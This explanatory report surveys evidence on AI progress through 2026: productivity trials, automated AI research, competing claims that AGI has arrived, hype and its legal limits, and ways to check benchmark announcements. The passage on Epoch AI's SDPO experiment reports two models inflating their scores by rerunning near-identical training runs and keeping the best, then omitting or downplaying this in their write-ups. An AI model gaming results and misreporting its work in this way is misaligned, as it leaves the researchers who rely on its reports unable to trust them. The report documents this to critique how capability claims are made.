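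The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of nearly 40%. The developers accepted less than 44% of the AI's code and spent time reading and correcting the rest. They also knew their projects so well that they needed less help than most programmers would.

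The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been from 2% to 39%. It also tested tools that developers soon replaced. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither estimate ruled out a slowdown.

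METR had by then lost confidence in the method. Many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30–50% of those who joined held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely understated the benefit. METR believed that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but could not measure how much more.

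The first trial's most lasting result is the gap between the effect developers perceived and the actual effect. They were paid professionals judging work they had just finished, yet they got even the direction of the effect wrong. This is a reason for caution about surveys in which staff estimate their own gains, including the one in which Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold improvement.

### AI research

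Forecasters with the shortest timelines expect AI to take over AI research, so that each system helps build a better one, which they often call recursive self-improvement. AI companies would not have to wait for regulators, hospitals or customers to change, because they use the tools they build. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that experts disagree about how to interpret laboratories' current use of AI in their research. Some see it as a sign that full automation is coming, and others as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

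In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. That September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

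The definition doesn't specify a success rate, and actual rates are still modest. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated that agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Many employers would be disappointed by an intern who failed at most day-long assignments, but agents work fast and can attempt many assignments at once.

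The results also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved starting one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers began delegating harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the agents' weak points. The same uncertainty affects Naam's argument that OpenAI's internal data show much slower progress than the benchmarks.

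In one survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they worked out ideas with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

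The amount of work agents do has grown much faster than the rate at which models improve. By October, the average OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays every day, 11 times as much as in May. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), progress since August 2025 has run at 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. That is about 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and more computing power could account for the difference. But most of the growth in agent use is so recent that its results may not yet have appeared in released models.

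Google's statements are harder to reconcile. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report from October, states in a heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The same week, Brin said that Google was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create their successors. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis as head of the laboratory in August, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

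The October finding was based on interviews with 12 senior staff and an internal index built from 92 tests, according to the Russian report on Google. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. These results do not rule out a real acceleration, because a few months of data may be too little to detect one.

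Timing may explain part of the conflict, since Google's Neon model came out in November, after the safety report. Wording may also contribute, because AI can do much of the work on a new model without making the whole process faster. Motives differ too. Kavukcuoglu was speaking for a company that was trying to catch up with its rivals and whose investors were worried about some $205 billion of spending on AI that year, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief as Gemini narrows* (2026). Anyone writing a safety report has some reason to lean the other way, because finding an acceleration would invite demands for stricter safeguards. The October report still deserves more weight, because it contains numbers that Google can update and others can compare.

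Epoch AI tried to test the ability directly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment built around a human invention called SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes:

1. Epoch chose two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had never seen the paper on SDPO.
2. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.
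3. Each model had to think of a new training method, write the code, run experiments and decide when to stop.
4. Epoch compared the improvement with the one that SDPO had achieved.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

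Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, even though they had written in their reasoning that this would inflate the numbers. Scores vary by chance, so if the standard deviation between identical runs is one point, the best of ten averages about 1.5 points above the mean even when the method does nothing. Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs and Fable 5's barely mentioned them, so a person would have to check everything, which takes up the time that automation was meant to save.

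Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match the SDPO paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The experiment covers a single invention, and the comparison is harsh because Epoch picked a human project that had succeeded, while many fail and never become papers. A fairer test would give human researchers the same starting point and budget and count how many matched SDPO. Still, other evidence is consistent with Epoch's. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

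AI has done better at improving a measured result within a fixed design. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites TTT-Discover, an AI method that made one small program used by the protein-prediction system AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human version. The specialists who set the task thought its strategy resembled that of the best human programmers but was "executed better". The post contrasts this with Muon, a training method people devised in 2024, which cut the time to train a small language model from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The gains are similar in size, but Muon came from original mathematical research, and others could then use it to train much larger models.

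### How long the lag might be

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for a short lag in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or further. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. Mathematicians had also seen AI do routine work well and original work badly, until it began proving famous conjectures. On this view, the agents' poor results in 2026 resemble those of mathematical systems shortly before they improved.

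Some people inside the laboratories expect even less time. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in autumn 2026 that full recursive self-improvement would begin in three to twelve months, unless governments slowed it down. That forecast can be checked by the end of 2027.

The analogy with mathematics is weakened by the difficulty of checking results in AI research. A computer can check a proof with certainty and little computation, so a system can make millions of attempts and learn from each. Testing a training method means running it, which is slow and expensive, and the results are noisy enough that Sol and Fable 5 were able to exploit the noise. AI research does give clearer feedback than management or medicine, so it will probably follow mathematics sooner than they do. Whether it will follow in two years depends largely on how well small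 experiments predict the results of large ones.

Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize is more doubtful. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. He had argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments, so a company with a million automated researchers but no more chips than before might not progress much faster. Under the speed-up formula, a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments would go only twice as fast even if AI did everything else instantly. The main reply to Erdil is that AI might also learn to choose better experiments and need fewer of them.

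In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast its abilities grow. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan wrote that the transformative effects would come "over decades".

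Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. The economist Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, and about half by 1919. Much of the productivity gain came even later, after owners had redesigned their factories around the new motors. AI users need less new equipment, and programmers adopted AI within about three years, so the precedent fits hospitals better than software firms.

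Patel and Kapoor's group could each be right about their own subject. AI might equal the best researchers in 2028 while schools, courts and hospitals took another 20 years to reorganise their work. They differ over what AI researchers of that quality could do in the meantime. If automated research soon produced machines that could do whole jobs, including the parts that current tests leave out, new firms could replace old organisations without waiting for them to adapt. But new firms would still need permits, customers and a safety record, and Waymo has spent years acquiring those one city at a time.

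## Claims that AGI is near or has arrived, 2023–2026

Since 2023, a Google vice president, four academics in California, the chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI have all said that AGI is already here. Unlike a forecast, such a claim can be checked now, but the answer depends on what the speaker means by AGI, and several of these speakers changed their definition or did not give one.

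### Definitions before 2026

In the 1990s, a few researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines called their goal AGI, though most of their colleagues considered such talk crazy. People now often use the term to cover both how many kinds of task a system can attempt and how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), separates the two. The first large language models, for example, could attempt many kinds of task but were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic alone.

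*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig, based its case mainly on the generality of current models. They argued that ChatGPT and its rivals could discuss almost any topic, attempt many kinds of task, handle images as well as text, work in dozens of languages, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples. They granted that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compared the models to ENIAC, built in 1945, which was also slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

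Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard was competence at nearly any information task that people can do, provided that someone can pose it in ordinary language and measure the result. A critic could refute their claim by collecting enough such tasks that the models did badly, but they did not say how many would be enough, and they preferred a scorecard to a yes-or-no verdict. Their conditions also exclude much of the open-ended work on which AI has since lagged, because there is no agreed way to measure it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) replied about a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, which treated the essay as one more in a long line of premature announcements.

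In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single threshold for AGI with grades. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one would match the top tenth. They gave the ChatGPT of the time the lowest grade, "emerging". A claim based on these percentiles can be refuted once someone fixes the list of tasks.

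OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a standard that is harder to meet, since AGI must "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system fails if people still do half of that work better. Anyone applying this standard must first decide whether to count tasks, jobs or wages, and whether to include physical work. No present system is close if physical work is included. Even on desk work, GPT-6 Astra fell well short when Epoch AI tried it on work done by Epoch's own staff.

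The charter also committed OpenAI to act on a belief that AGI is near. If a safety-conscious project came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029 would put Google DeepMind roughly at that point, but OpenAI can always argue that Google DeepMind is not close enough or not careful enough.

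OpenAI has since used looser wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without specifying which humans or which tasks. In April 2026, Altman's *Our principles* repeated that the company's mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, but did not define AGI. The German news site heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), saw less emphasis on AGI than in the charter and more on who would hold power.

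Altman's own statements about AGI have varied. In September 2023 he announced, perhaps as a joke, that AGI "has been achieved internally", then withdrew the statement within hours. When rumours of a secret AGI spread in January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI had not built one and told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold, according to Fortune (2025). By that summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Late in the year he said that it "kinda went whooshing by", and Windows Central quotes him admitting that "we never defined that". Only the January denial committed him to much, because it would have been plainly false if OpenAI had secretly built one.

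Others also became less enthusiastic about the term in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in April that AGI would arrive "within three to five years" and by August was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. His change of emphasis does not alter the April forecast, under which AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2030.

### The *Nature* essay and its critics

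Four academics at the University of California San Diego made a more careful case that AGI had arrived, in a comment published by *Nature* in early 2026. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, and his co-authors, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, study machine learning, language and cognition. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they required ability in many fields and strong performance within each. They did not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either, or require a machine to think as people do.

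They sorted the evidence into three tiers:

1. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins olympiad gold medals, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about practical and creative matters.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had passed the first two tiers. They did not think AGI required the third, because few people would pass it. AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures later in 2026, so the case that AI has reached the third tier is now stronger than when they wrote.

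Models can fail parts of this standard. Those of 2023, for instance, could not reach gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad. But without a single decisive test, it is unclear how many failures would outweigh the successes. Chen and colleagues answered the objection that models invent facts by saying that people have false memories, and the objection that models have no bodies by saying that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence. Each reply is reasonable, but enough replies of this kind could excuse almost any failure.

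In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accused Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI, a term earlier researchers had used for flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They also argued that strong benchmark performance may not carry over to even slightly different work.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even if the input included a warning that the evidence was uncertain. A test that scored only the ratings would have missed this difference, which could matter to anyone relying on the ratings.

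The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. It includes an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms reported meaningful returns. Both predate the systems of 2026, and firms can be slow to profit from a capable technology, as factory owners were with electric motors.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that a right output does not prove that the right process produced it. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds succeeded with photographs they had never seen, though few would credit them with flexible reasoning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already answered this type of objection. They wrote that if a system passes a test but seems not to deserve it, critics should improve the test instead of insisting on a particular design. The news experiment is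 a good example of such an improvement. The two sides still disagree about whether the models' failures resemble ordinary human lapses or show that the models are competent only in the situations that were tested.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject the question of whether AGI is near or has arrived. They doubt that human intelligence is truly general, and consider AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form.

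### Huang and Brockman

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, discussed AGI on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman defined AGI as an AI system that could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion, and asked how long it would take to arrive. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

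Huang then explained that Fridman had said a billion and "didn't say forever". He said an AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, and the business might close soon afterwards. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Huang's example is ambitious, although the trade magazine R&D World called his working definition modest. It has three billion people paying 50 cents each, for a total of $1.5 billion, and ChatGPT has about a third as many users. Fridman's standard, an AI-run company worth $1 billion, is unusually easy to check because such a company either exists or does not. Huang did not name one and said only that one was possible, which failed attempts cannot disprove.

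On 7 September 2026 Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with the release of GPT-6 Astra. His post gave no criterion for AGI against which Astra could be tested. It also conflicted with his claim in March that AGI already existed, so he must have changed either his view or his definition of AGI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more specific in the spring of 2026 than at the launch. He said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had been reached, and that it would come within a couple of years. By AGI he meant a system able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though he expected its abilities to be "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at some easy ones. A system could be shown to fall short of that standard, because anyone with access can look for ordinary computer work that it can't do.

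Astra came out on 3 September. The title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes Brockman's closing words at a briefing for reporters. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Fortune (2026), he linked the new era to Astra's ability to operate ordinary software, and said AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of one big moment.

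When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but he now called it "this blurry thing".

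Altman had gone further two days before the launch, when he described AGI on a podcast as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Sources' *Trailer* dates the podcast to 1 September. His remark is compatible with Brockman's. The problem is that if a term has no agreed meaning, a company can announce that the thing has arrived without committing itself to anything.

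Some of the objections to Brockman also used an unsuitable standard. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra had trivial failures an eight-year-old would avoid. It probably does, but Brockman had said in the spring that AGI would have such failures. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made a stronger objection, that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support the claim. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

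### The argument that the claims are marketing

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the vagueness of the term "AGI" is useful to AI companies. They say that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial arrangements of whoever is trying to build it, and that the promise of abundance helps executives raise money and avoid accountability. In their account, promises of AGI also helped to justify Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre project, and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States.

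The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a similar effect on governments and investors. If AGI seems inevitable, officials have an excuse to leave present harms alone, and companies have a reason to keep buying chips and building data centres. The institute notes that people who promised technical solutions in the past had to explain how the technology would solve the problem, whereas an executive can now say that AGI will work out how to solve climate change.

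In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) offers a theory of why such promises last. Ordinary hype concerns the near future, so a poor product soon disappoints people. "Deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some vague later time, which are nearly impossible to check now. Broad promises also survive failure better than narrow ones, because their supporters can change the application or the name and carry on.

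Belsunces Gonçalves built the theory from selected statements by AI leaders, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is. Its definition of deep hype covers a promise of abundance in the distant future, but fits Brockman's claim less well. He was describing a model that people could use within days, and his claim was vague about what counts as AGI rather than about the date.

According to a September 2026 opinion article from NDTV, OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round in March at a valuation of $852 billion. That was more than 40 times its annualised revenue, which had reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors paying such prices expect enormous growth. A belief that AGI is close makes that growth easier to imagine, though rapidly rising sales could justify some of that expectation without AGI.

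Huang has a financial interest too. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteed up to $105 billion of the value of a data-centre campus that OpenAI was leasing. When he announced AGI in September, he was praising an OpenAI product trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

### Insiders who speak against their interest

A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. If Huang would have praised Astra in the same terms whatever it could do, his praise is not evidence for or against what he said. Critics who point out that people profit from making claims about AGI still need evidence about the technology to show that AGI is a myth. The AI Now Institute offers a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, though that survey is now well over a year old.

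The critics also have a stake in the answer, so a reader who ignored all interested parties would have few people left to consult. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their article, and Marcus has argued for decades that methods like today's would fall short.

Some insiders also say things that could cost them money. American courts sometimes admit a second-hand statement as evidence because it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. The same reasoning makes these insiders' statements more credible. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, so the signatories might well have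 lost money if the government had done what they asked.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown that September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposed a general pause. An executive who thought self-improving AI was only a sales pitch would have little reason to ask for legal limits on it.

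Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken".

The critics reply that warnings can be good for business. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford outside tests and government reviews more easily than small rivals can. The AI Now Institute distrusts the warnings for another reason, arguing that talk of catastrophe presents flawed systems as all-powerful and encourages governments to race for them. Sacks and the institute disagree about much else in AI policy, which makes their shared distrust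 of the warnings somewhat more credible.

The objection applies most strongly to the executives. A law that slows every company leaves each one's competitive position roughly unchanged, so Amodei would give up much less by supporting it than by stopping alone. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. A company that delays its own product makes a clearer sacrifice. OpenAI delayed Astra, according to Axios, to add safety tests after finding that the model might be dangerously good at hacking, but the delay also advertised the model's power.

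Regulatory capture explains the employees' letter less well, because most signatories would gain little from rules that kept out small rivals, although those with shares might gain something. It explains the resignations worst, because people who leave a company give up their salaries and no longer benefit from its future in the same way. But those who resign are the most worried of a large staff, so a few departures are weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks. Robinson's complaint was also about how OpenAI was run, which is not evidence about when AGI will come.

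Some AI company leaders have also played down the hype, apparently against their own interest. Altman gained nothing obvious from telling his followers in January 2025 to expect far less. NDTV reports that Hassabis, who still defines AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, has said that people are watering the definition down and that fundraising is one reason for the hype.

This evidence is mainly about whether people believe their own claims. Many people who know the systems well have given something up to act on their belief that AI is advancing rapidly, so it is hard to argue that such talk is only marketing. But people can be sincere and still badly wrong, as Herbert Simon seems to have been about chess.

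### What a false claim can cost

American authorities have taken action over false or exaggerated claims about companies' use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system that chose investments, but it had never developed that ability. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when the rate of automation was effectively zero and contractors did the work by hand.

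The Federal Trade Commission has held AI companies to the "reasonable basis" rule that it once applied to Commodore. It alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. In 2025 the commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent tests had put the figure at 53%.

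In each case the regulator could compare a definite statement with a fact about an existing product. Claims about AGI mostly avoid this comparison, for several reasons:

- **Vague praise.** Courts treat boasts that no reasonable buyer would rely on as "puffery", which is legal. "Welcome to the AGI era" probably qualifies.
- **Opinion.** In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Brockman said that he "personally" believed AGI had arrived. He could be liable if he did not believe it, or if he left out facts that made the opinion misleading, but either would be hard to prove.
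- **Forecasts.** A 1995 law protects public companies' predictions if they come with meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false.

A company therefore takes more legal risk by being specific. If OpenAI advertised that Astra could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, which was Brockman's standard in the spring, the Federal Trade Commission could ask to see the tests supporting that claim. It could ask much less about a claim that refers to an "era". Executives who want to avoid lawsuits have a reason to choose the least informative version of the claim.

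Companies lose some of this protection when they first sell shares to the public, as NDTV expects OpenAI and Anthropic to do, because the 1995 law does not cover initial public offerings. Investors who buy the shares can also sue the company over an important false statement in its registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. An outsider can therefore compare what a company's leaders say about AGI on podcasts with what the company is willing to put in that document.

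## How to check a capability announcement

Developers make most capability announcements on their own websites and at press briefings, where vague wording carries little legal risk. Outsiders have to judge these claims by the evidence that comes with them. That evidence is strong if the developer could hardly have produced it if the system lacked the ability.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table runs from the evidence that is easiest to produce for a false claim to the evidence that is hardest.

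| Evidence | How a developer could produce it for a false claim |
|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | Film many attempts and show the best moments |
| Developer's own benchmark score | Train on similar tasks, try many settings and publish the highest score |
| Independent rerun of the benchmark | Train on similar tasks, since the tester uses the same public ones |
| Held-out test | Train on close imitations of the hidden tasks, or on leaked ones |
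| Use by outsiders at a known cost | Impress early users with easy tasks, which gets harder as more people bring their own work |
| Machine-checked result | Exploit a mistake in the formal statement or a bug in the checker |

The order is only a rule of thumb. A carefully measured score from a developer that publishes its method can be better evidence than a careless rerun. Users can also misjudge how much a system helps them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

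A well-known example of a misleading demonstration is a Google video from December 2023, in which the company's new Gemini model seemed to chat with a person in real time about drawings and objects. When the person silently made three hand shapes, the model recognised the game of rock, paper, scissors. According to Google's own written account, staff had given the model still pictures and typed questions. For the hand shapes, they had shown it all three pictures together, with the hint that it was a game. Google admitted in a note with the video that it had cut delays and shortened answers, but viewers would still have thought that the model could follow live video and speech.

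Developers can edit a demonstration and be open about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, has a footnote explaining that the clips are edited excerpts and that the times shown are real. Viewers can therefore judge the model's speed, but not how often it fails.

Who grades the results also matters. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think both scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google's result had official certification. Accepting Google's score therefore required less trust in the company than accepting OpenAI's did.

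### How an honest-looking score can mislead

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or answers were in a model's training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tried to prevent this by scoring models on private tasks in its first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, which ask the test-taker to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the right colours in its reasoning about grids of numbers, even though the foundation hadn't named the benchmark or explained which colour each number stood for. The model had therefore probably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

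Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't fully solve the problem. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, most of the hidden tasks will resemble something the model has practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it.

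Testing a model on new tasks can show how much to trust an old score. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models' training data might have covered these flaws, so it built another version from 20 flaws in Google's Chrome browser dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on it and Sol scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may not allow the required kind of attack. Still, the 100% is weak evidence of how Astra would do with a newly discovered flaw, though Astra outscored Sol on both versions.

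Selective reporting, which Epoch AI caught two models doing in its test of automated research, can mislead even when every reported result is true. With repeated attempts at one problem,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. A system that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Its developer can then truthfully announce that it solved the problem, although a customer who tries once will probably see it fail.

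The formula assumes that each attempt is independent, which is often false. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a system can work out what a program does without its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Most of the tasks it failed were therefore probably ones it could rarely solve. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it solved most of the tasks it had first failed when given more attempts. When developers publish both figures, readers can better tell whether a system fails tasks because it is unreliable or because it can't do them.

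The software around a model during a test, called a harness, can also supply some of the ability that the score appears to measure. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, and zero without it. On another game, the model scored zero either way. The researchers' strategy suited the first game, but the model had not become better at unfamiliar games.

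The model that a developer tests may differ from the one it sells. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted its Llama 4 scores by testing an internal version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI openly ran its ExploitBench tests without the safeguards that make the public version of Astra refuse such requests. Those scores help readers judge how dangerous the model could be, but not what an ordinary customer can do with it.

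### GPT-6 Astra and the 99.9% score

OpenAI launched Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which Brockman based his talk of an AGI era. The benchmark consists of simple-looking games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the benchmark came out in March, the best model scored 0.5%.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level that the AI system completes,

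level score = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the AI needs)²

up to a limit slightly above the human standard. A system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1% for that level, and a system that needs twice as many as a person scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. A score of 63% therefore doesn't mean that the system solved 63% of the games. A system that finished every level but needed 26% more actions than people did would also score about 63%.

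ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the foundation's own results on 55 games that it keeps off the internet. The foundation ran Astra in two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort. Four of those levels appear here, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
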